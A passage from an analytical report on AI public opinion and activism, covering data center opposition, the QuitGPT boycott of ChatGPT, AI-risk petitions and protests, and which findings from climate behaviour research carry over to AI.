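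A data center counted as "blocked or delayed" may still open. In the two years to March 2025, opponents blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion. Many of the delayed projects would have been late anyway. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the data centers planned for 2026 to be late, and Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, lists limited power and shortages of grid equipment among the causes, alongside local opposition. Developers have also started to fight back, with some early victories, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

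Even if many of the delays would have happened anyway, this is a lot of action for an issue that so few voters rank first. It also seems to involve some sacrifice. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) reports that companies have offered communities investment, cheaper internet and cash, and that most residents still say no. "Most" is a journalist's impression, not a count, but turning down money is better evidence of a strong attitude than a poll answer is.

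People who oppose data centers are rarely motivated by catastrophic risk. Data Center Watch describes the opposition as "largely motivated by local concerns", and lists utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. Fortune quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who complained that the cost of new infrastructure goes to "the consumers of the utility" and not to the developer.

Local planning also removes several of the obstacles that keep climate concern from turning into action. A proposed data center has an address, a hearing on a known date and officials who can reject it. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac University: "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." Neighbors also see one another at the meetings and can tell whether they have won.

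These campaigns may do more to slow AI than actions meant to slow it. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on short-term computing, which it said costs significantly more than computing bought under long contracts. That suggests capacity is scarce, so blocking a data center could leave developers with less computing or make them pay more for it. But a company can build in another county or country, and nobody has shown that local opposition has delayed a new AI model. Opponents who mainly want lower bills would also have no reason to object if the same computers were installed elsewhere.

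Opposition to data centers is now moving from local planning boards to state legislatures. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, in 14 states altogether. A statewide moratorium makes it harder for developers to move a project to another county, but they can still move it to another state.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

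The largest consumer campaign against an AI company is QuitGPT, which asks people to cancel ChatGPT. It began early in 2026, after public records showed that the Brockmans had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump. That donation was separate from their gift to Leading the Future. Organizers also objected to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of a résumé-screening tool built on an OpenAI model.

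The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*. Anthropic had wanted legal guarantees that the military would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

Figures from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower give an independent measure of what users did. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on February 28 from the day before. Its daily US users fell by 13% that day and another 5% the next. Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store from 124th a month earlier.

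The 13% drop is less dramatic than it looks because February 28 was a Saturday, when fewer people are at work or school than on a Friday. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down only 2%. A 295% rise in uninstalls can also involve few people if uninstalls are normally rare, and Lee doesn't say how many there were.

The organizers' own totals are hard to interpret because they combine different things:

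- Early on they had more than 17,000 pledges to cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.
- In early March they claimed 2.5 million people, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. This included anyone who had canceled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott.
- By June they claimed four million, a number that mixes signatures, social media shares and app data, according to Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. In the same month Everything-PR gave their count of pledges to cancel as 700,000.

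In March the organizers also claimed that 1.5 million people had canceled paid subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. At $20 a month, those subscriptions would bring in $360 million a year, or about 3% of the $13.1 billion OpenAI reportedly earned in 2025.

The real loss was probably smaller. The figure of 1.5 million cancellations in March is hard to reconcile with only 700,000 pledges to cancel in June. Lisa reports that the four largest providers keep only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year, so many who canceled in protest would soon have left anyway. OpenAI has not published cancellation figures that could settle the matter. Campaign materials cite a fall in ChatGPT's market share from 87% to 65% over a year, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* notes that it was already losing share to competitors. ChatGPT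 reached a billion monthly users in June, during the boycott.

Most of the boycott's stated reasons concern political donations, immigration enforcement and the military. The reason closest to catastrophic risk is autonomous weapons. Organizers recommended Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as replacements for ChatGPT and did not ask people to stop using AI. The MediaPost columnist, who canceled ChatGPT and signed up for Claude, did not expect the loss of one $20 subscription to hurt OpenAI, and compared canceling to writing a cranky letter to the chief executive.

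The same column cites Lucy Atkinson, who studies advertising at the University of Texas and doubts that many people will give up the largest technology companies, because their products are part of so many daily activities. The columnist adds that boycotts do best when consumers have an alternative. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a boycott to slow AI down. ChatGPT users could leave easily because Claude was available, and far fewer would probably have left if they had been asked to give up chatbots altogether. A boycott could still help if it taught companies that they would lose customers over a particular decision, such as dropping a safety commitment. QuitGPT shows that users can react to a company's conduct within a day, although they were reacting to a different issue.

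### Worried people who use AI

Concern about AI has risen along with its use. TechSpot cites a June 2026 survey in which 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and about one in four used them every day.

Many of these users must be worried. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 64% think AI is developing too quickly, at least 13% are in both groups, because the two figures add up to 113%. The same calculation with the 91% who consider guardrails important gives an overlap of at least 40%. The real overlaps are probably larger, because these are the lowest values that the percentages allow.

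Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a company called Verb, told a CNBC event that "all the people that are saying they're anti-data center" and anti-AI are using AI. He doubted that they would find it easy to give up ChatGPT in exchange for getting rid of data centers. Verb helps people sell their personal data, including for AI training, so Beschloss has an interest in the industry's growth.

The charge of hypocrisy is weak. Someone who uses Claude every day can sincerely want the government to test it, just as a person who drives to work can support a fuel tax. Beschloss's trade would be a good test of how much people care, but nobody is offering it. A person who stops using AI now loses a useful tool, and every data center keeps running.

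Using AI does count against the claim that these people consider it so wrong that they want no part in it. Few people seem to refuse AI on principle, though nobody knows exactly how few. The 51% who don't use chatbots include people who object to AI, people who have no use for it and people who have never tried it, so they can't all be counted as abstaining out of worry.

### Signatures, protests and letters

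Signing a statement is one of the easiest actions, and it has produced the clearest expression of concern about catastrophe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signers called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

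The statement's introduction listed several dangers, including extinction, unemployment, loss of freedom and threats to national security, so a signature doesn't show which of them a person had in mind. The United States still has no such ban. For comparison, TechSpot reports that a petition against a proposed data center in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026.

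Protests aimed specifically at catastrophic risk have involved far fewer people. In June 2025 about 60 people demonstrated with the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused Google of breaking a safety promise by releasing a model without publishing details of how it had been tested. Two months later, PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation. The protest may have helped persuade them, but a small group with a specific complaint might have done so without protesting.

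That September the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI, which it did not do. In the Campbell paradigm, a hunger strike reveals an extremely strong attitude, but so few people do anything comparable that it is almost no evidence of what the public thinks. There is no official count of people who have joined protests about AI, and a total would be hard to interpret because many of these protests are about jobs, art or data centers.

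Letters to legislators are even harder to count. Congressional offices do not publish how much mail they get on each subject, and advocacy groups can count only the messages sent through their own websites. For climate change, George Mason and Yale instead asked a national sample whether they had contacted an official in the past year. A similar question about AI, with a follow-up asking why, would be cheap to add to an existing poll.

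Better records exist for formal consultations, in which a government agency asks the public for written comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three of them:

| Country and subject | Comments | Who sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI (2023) | 510 | 36% of the published comments came from individuals |
| United States, AI models that anyone can download (2024) | 326 | 74% from individuals |
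| Colombia, a plan for ethical and sustainable AI | 73 | 58% from academia |

Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the governments had publicized its consultation widely, so most people probably never knew they could comment. The three tiny numbers therefore don't show that few people cared. Climate surveys show a similar lack of requests to act. Because so few people commented, each comment was a large part of the total. One of 326 is about 0.3%, nearly a million times the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from one subscription.

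That large share seems to have had little influence. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three countries did not appear responsive to the comments they received. This is hard to confirm from published documents, since an official can change a draft because of a comment without mentioning it. But people who never learn whether anyone read their comments have little reason to write again.

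Not everyone who commented wanted AI to slow down. The American consultation was about open models, whose "weights" (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are free to download. Many people who worry about catastrophe oppose releasing the most powerful models this way, because a developer can't take one back once others have copied it. Of the 241 individuals who commented, 81 were anonymous, and the anonymous commenters strongly favored open models.

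## Which climate findings carry over to AI

Few researchers have tested climate findings on AI directly. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) suggest that tracking actual and perceived support, as Andre and colleagues did for climate, could help grassroots efforts on AI. They also describe a database of about 1,800 survey questions about AI, but the vast majority concern what people know or believe, and only a few can show what people do.

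One older survey, published in 2019, did ask Americans about both risks. They put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45% and of failure to address climate change at 56%, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. They gave the two almost the same score for impact, lower than the scores for the 13 other global risks in the survey, which included terrorist attacks and water shortages. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, so the survey is weak evidence about opinion in 2026.

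Without direct tests, the best approach is to ask what each climate finding depends on and whether AI meets that condition.

| Climate finding | What it depends on | Does AI meet the condition? | Does the finding carry over? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone does little | People lack something other than facts | Mostly, but many may not know whom to contact | Yes | Moderate |
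| Defaults, incentives and feedback change household behavior | A repeated private behavior that affects the problem | No | No | High |
| Direct requests and easy steps get people to act | People who already agree, and something they can do at once | Yes | Yes, for signing and writing | Fairly high |
| Messages about collective efficacy increase advocacy | Past successes that people find credible | Yes for data centers, barely for catastrophic risk | Partly | Low |
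| Correcting beliefs about others does little to change behavior | A correction changes opinions more than actions | Probably | Yes | Moderate |
| Fitting the message to the party sometimes helps | The parties' supporters want different things | Less than for climate | For some arguments | Low |

### Information and household tools

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, found that people who know more about AI are more likely to support regulating it. This could mean that teaching people about AI would increase support, or that people who want regulation read more about AI. Either way, support is already high, and in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures.

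Practical information is more promising. Most registered voters in Yale's climate survey didn't know which officials to contact, and AI bills are newer than climate bills and probably less familiar.

More information about AI can also reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's environmental effects to 2,142 Americans as either positive or negative. The positive version lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing AI-enabled technology.

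Defaults, incentives and feedback carry over poorly to AI because one person's use of it has little effect on its safety. A home energy report helps because using less electricity usually means lower emissions. A similar letter comparing a family's chatbot use with its neighbors' might get the family to use chatbots less, but this would hardly make AI safer, any more than canceling one subscription would. Defaults could still matter for large buyers. For example, a government could buy AI only from developers that had passed an independent safety test, unless an official made a case for an exception. But adopting that rule would be a political decision, and the household trials don't show how to get a government to make it.

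### Requests and past successes

The finding that requests can prompt action is the most likely to carry over, because most people already favor stricter rules and the steps can be easy. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* gives visitors a script for phoning their representative about a bipartisan bill that would require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. The page's text comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials.

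*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that ControlAI had about 50,000 email subscribers in the United Kingdom, who had sent just over 10,000 emails. If nobody wrote twice, about one subscriber in five had written. That is a good response for a campaign, but these people had already joined a mailing list about AI risk, so the general public would respond less. The essay estimates that the emails persuaded 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign the group's statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. There was no comparison group, and some of those parliamentarians might have signed anyway.

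Campaigners also need a victory to describe in an efficacy message. The message in Goldwert's megastudy described the Sunrise Movement's part in passing climate policies. The nearest equivalent for AI is the 2025 defeat of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Action Network's online letter-writing campaign *Stop Congress from deregulating AI* says that "Americans spoke up" and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a tax and spending bill.

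Public pressure may have contributed, but the ban had other opponents. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* lists state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors, many of whom had their own powers to defend. The 99 to 1 vote suggests the ban's supporters had given up by then, so it doesn't show how many senators changed their minds because of letters. The victory only preserved the states' power to regulate, and Action Network was asking people to write again because supporters were trying to attach the ban to the military budget.

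Halted data centers are better examples, because residents can see that a project near them was canceled after they objected, but they are much less relevant to someone who fears human extinction. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), most Americans said that AI able to match experts should never be developed, or should be developed only once developers had shown it was safe and controllable. Yet many expected companies to develop advanced AI anyway. An efficacy message about catastrophic risk would have to overcome that fatalism, and citing a canceled construction project probably wouldn't be enough.

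### Whether people misjudge opinion on AI

No published study seems to have asked people to guess how many others worry about catastrophic AI risk or want AI regulated. The closest evidence suggests the opposite of the climate pattern, in which people underestimate others' concern. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) found, in a survey and three laboratory experiments with 1,070 participants in total, that people consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI. Those who underestimated this more were less willing to adopt AI themselves.

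So people may wrongly believe that most others around them are skeptical of AI, which is the opposite of underestimating how many are worried. But the study was about adopting AI, and a person can like using a chatbot and still want its developer regulated. If people tend to underestimate how common any widespread opinion is, as the climate results suggest, they could underestimate both enthusiasm for AI tools and support for AI regulation.

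Students may instead overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report describes a large gap between how much students admit to using AI and how much they think their peers use it. Students may be hiding some of their use, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from misjudging their peers.

Research on policies to protect future generations is a useful comparison because these policies are less partisan than climate policy. Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, asked 1,000 Americans about 20 such policies, including longer-term reviews of legislation and a retirement age for judges. None was about AI. Support averaged 80%, but a second sample of 1,000 estimated it at only about 41%. Democrats and Republicans were off by similar amounts.

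Guesses were almost as low for solar and wind power on public land, which had the same level of support. People can evidently misjudge support for an issue that isn't partisan. The rough formula that fitted the climate guesses gives 45% here. While 86% would require AI companies to meet safety standards, the formula predicts that people would guess 47% on average. A pollster could check this with one extra question.

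Law and colleagues suggest another reason for the error. When a government fails to act, people may find it more comfortable to assume that the public doesn't care than to conclude that the political system isn't working. People could easily make the same assumption about AI.

If people do underestimate support for AI regulation, correcting them may not get them to act. When Law and colleagues showed some participants the true level of support for ten of the policies, those participants then supported the policies more themselves. But the researchers had chosen the policies whose support people misjudged most, and they measured only opinions. Tiede's group also found that a correction raised stated willingness, but they saw no obvious effect on donations.

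### Messages for each party

Americans of both parties want AI under human control, so a campaign on that theme may not need separate versions for each party. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left-right ideology did not affect whether people supported regulation or which kind they preferred.

Party matters more when the subject is international competition. A survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important to be the world leader in AI. In its September poll, AP-NORC found the parties further apart on competition and on limiting environmental harm than on human control or protecting workers. A message about data centers and carbon emissions could therefore put Republicans off, while a security message might appeal to them. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings about weapons of mass destruction worked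 mainly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Most of the evidence on party measures opinions or comes from small samples, so any advice about tailoring messages by party deserves little confidence.

Tailoring messages to each party could also make the parties disagree about AI more than they do now, if Democrats hear about it mostly as an environmental problem and Republicans hear about it mostly as a race with China.

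### What makes AI harder

Anyone can look up measurements of climate change. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and several agencies publish the global temperature. There are many tests of what AI models can do, but no agreed measure of how dangerous they are. People who fear AI therefore can't easily tell whether the danger is growing or whether a new law has reduced it, which makes it hard for campaigns to show progress.

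Experts also disagree much more about the probability of an AI catastrophe than climate scientists do about whether humans are warming the planet. Citing the scientific consensus is a standard climate message, but there is no consensus to cite on the chance that AI will cause extinction. Experts and the public do have similar views on control and regulation. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, 57% of AI experts and 55% of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and both groups worried more that regulation would be too lax than too strict.

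The third difficulty is that people benefit from AI every day, and using it may change how much they worry about it. Drivers benefit from gasoline too, but learning to drive doesn't make people less worried about carbon dioxide. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults and found that experience with tools such as ChatGPT was among the main factors related to how concerned people were. They also review earlier studies in which people with more experience or knowledge of AI generally had more positive attitudes. Concern could therefore weaken as use spreads, but so far use and worry have both risen overall, and young adults are among the heaviest users and the harshest critics.

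### What makes AI easier

Billions of people and millions of businesses burn fossil fuels, while only a few companies develop the most powerful AI. A law covering those companies could change how they develop AI without changing how any household lives. But a few rich companies can also organize politically more easily than millions of small emitters. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website, political groups focused on AI had raised more than $200 million for the 2026 elections.

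The parties are also less divided over AI than over climate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said she would have done about the same, compared with 6% to 7% on immigration.

This advantage may not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports that state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022, some with strong support from both parties. It also finds signs that chances for cooperation have since become rarer and that the public is dividing too. Climate change also became more partisan in the United States after the 1980s.

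AI safety rules would probably burden households less directly than climate policy does. A carbon tax raises the price of driving to work, and in 2018 a planned increase in fuel tax set off months of "yellow vest" protests in France. The developer would be the first to pay for a safety test of a new AI model. Households could still face higher subscription prices or wait longer for a useful medical tool, but they would be less likely to notice these effects than a higher fuel price.

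### An illustration of the willing-to-active ratio

In the George Mason surveys, 28% of Americans would contact an official about global warming if asked, and 8% had done so. That is about two people in seven. Suppose that 20% would contact an official about AI. This number is invented, because no poll seems to have asked. If the climate ratio held for AI, then

share who have written = 20% × (8 / 28) ≈ 5.7%

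That is about 15 million US adults a year. Tiede's ratio, in which 4% donated out of 37% who said they would, instead gives 2.2%, or about 6 million. Both estimates are far higher than the 195,000 messages ControlAI counts, even if each message came from a different person.

Part of the difference is that ControlAI is a single organization, and people also contact officials about AI by other routes.

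The illustration may fail mainly because the ratio depends on how often people are asked to act. Environmental groups have spent decades building mailing lists, yet only about 20% of registered voters say anyone has ever asked them to contact an official about global warming. If only 2% of adults had been asked to do the same about AI, and the 20% of them who were willing did so, 0.4% of adults, or about one million people, would have written to an official. The climate ratio may therefore reflect how often campaigners have asked people to act more than how strongly people feel.

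### If people lack an outlet

People who are concerned about AI may do little about it because they have no way to act, because their concern is shallow, or because they have left the matter to others. Each explanation leads to a different prediction.

If people lack a way to act on their concern, offering one should produce action. Local opposition to data centers is the best evidence for this, and the boycott of ChatGPT also fits. But neither case was mainly about catastrophic risk, and nobody randomly chose who got the opportunity to act.

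There is little evidence on whether people worried about catastrophic AI risk would act if they had an easy, credible way to do so. Most people don't use services such as 5 Calls, but most have probably never heard of them, so low use is only weak evidence that they wouldn't act. A fair test would offer an easy, credible action to a random sample of worried people, but no such study on AI risk appears to have been published.

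### If opinions are shallow

Shallow opinions should shift with the wording of a question and collapse when it includes a trade-off. There is some evidence that opinions about AI shift with wording, since polls from the same year disagree about whether Americans are evenly split on AI or mostly worried. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* repeated one of these polls with 500 US adults, used AI-assisted interviews to explore their answers, and found that they were thinking of different things when they heard "AI". Someone picturing a chatbot and someone picturing an autonomous weapon can give opposite answers without either opinion being shallow, but a total that combines their answers is hard to interpret.

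The preference for safety is steadier. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals that varied at random and asked which they preferred. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first, and the preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Safety-first proposals did better in all seven countries, though in China the difference was not statistically significant.

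A gap of 12 points means safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%. That understates the preference, because in many pairs both proposals had the same goal. If half the pairs were like this, safety won about 62% of the pairs in which the goals differed. That is a clear majority but far below the 86% who favored safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll, perhaps because respondents choosing between proposals had to weigh several features at once.

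Mentioning a drawback of AI regulation has not made support for it collapse either. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April poll of 2,702 registered voters by the firm Change Research. Most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China, and more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. In an earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 66% of Americans favored policies to limit rapid AI development. Mentioning that China might become the leader weakened that support, but only a minority came to favor rapid development.

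The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that mandatory safety standards beat every alternative in its survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and wrote the alternatives, so this result deserves less weight than Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

In all these polls, the burden falls on the country or on AI companies. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would pay $10 a month more for software, or wait two years longer for a new drug. People who hold their opinion even if it means losing a lead over China might change it if they had to make these sacrifices themselves.

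Some people clearly feel strongly about AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes dozens of hostile written comments from voters, including a parent who said that ChatGPT had "brainwashed" a teenage daughter. So concern about AI doesn't seem to be just an artifact of polling. But the researchers didn't formally code the comments, and people who write comments in a survey tend to have strong feelings. Most people could still have a settled preference for caution but not care enough to give up much for it.

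### If people leave it to others

If people are delegating, their concern should be related to how much they trust the institutions that would handle AI, but the results conflict. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that support for slowing or banning advanced AI was more common among people who trusted the government more and less common among those who trusted AI companies more. Lundgren and Tallberg found no relation between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms.

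The studies used different questions, two years apart. Lundgren and Tallberg also combined data from seven countries, so a relation that holds in the United States could disappear from their results if it were absent or reversed in China or India. But neither study tests delegation well. If people delegate, then among equally worried people, those who trust regulators will do less themselves, and both studies measured support for regulation rather than whether people acted.

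Other polls make it seem unlikely that people are content to leave AI to governments and companies. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how President Trump was handling AI. A review published by Brookings concludes that people trust neither technology companies nor governments to implement AI regulation on their own. In the five-country Seismic survey, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. People who trusted regulators to handle the problem would also have little reason to worry that regulation will be too lax.

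Many people could still be leaving AI to others reluctantly, because they think it is the government's job and don't see what they could add. From the outside, they are hard to distinguish from people who want to help but have no way to. But someone who thinks regulation is the government's job might refuse even an easy and effective way to help.

### Denial and avoidance

People may also do nothing because thinking about the danger is unpleasant. Kollmuss and Agyeman list denial and delegation among the ways people protect themselves from distressing news about the environment. The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001 in a Norwegian town where people knew about climate change and were troubled by it, but kept it out of everyday conversation.

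Outright denial does not describe public reactions to AI well. A third of Americans tell pollsters that AI poses a high risk of human extinction, and in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned. The kind of avoidance Norgaard described could still be common, because people can tell a pollster they are afraid and avoid the subject the rest of the time.

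If fear makes people avoid a subject, the most frightened people will talk and read about AI less than those who are moderately worried, and vivid warnings will reduce action. In Sinclair's climate study, imagining oneself in a bad future raised intentions more than any other exercise. This is evidence against avoidance, though people may not act on their intentions. In the 63-country megastudy, however, the message that made people feel bad about the climate reduced work on the tree-planting task. Some participants may have wanted to get away from the subject, or they may have been tired.

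### The case that climate is the wrong model

Much of the progress on emissions came from government policy and cheaper energy rather than from changes in how the public behaved. France built most of its nuclear reactors after the 1973 oil crisis because it wanted to import less oil. In the United States, emissions from power plants fell largely because natural gas and renewable energy became cheaper than coal. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, mainly because of government subsidies and large-scale manufacturing in China. Voters in some countries supported those subsidies, but few people had to become activists or change their habits.

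The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, also dealt with taxes and drug prices and passed the Senate by one vote. Few voters at the time ranked climate as their top issue. If governments can cut emissions while the attitude-behavior gap remains wide, then closing the gap may matter little to the outcome, even though researchers have studied how to do so for decades. AI safety might likewise depend on a few officials and company leaders, or on engineers finding safeguards cheap enough for every developer to adopt.

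Nuclear power may be a better model for AI than climate change. Lundgren and Tallberg note that public preferences on regulating nuclear power have been highly sensitive to perceived risk and dramatic events. If AI is similar, one serious accident could do more to turn concern into policy than years of careful messaging, and the public's low level of activity in 2026 would be a poor predictor of what it does later.

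This argument is strong against applying the household research to AI, but weaker against applying the research on political action. In 2025, the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from a bill that also repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act. That climate law might have lasted longer if more voters had been willing to defend it.

In Britain, about 200,000 people contacted their members of Parliament during Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with almost no opposition. The main parties were competing to look green at the time, so the campaign wasn't the only cause. ControlAI's count of messages about superintelligence is already close to 200,000, although one person can send several.
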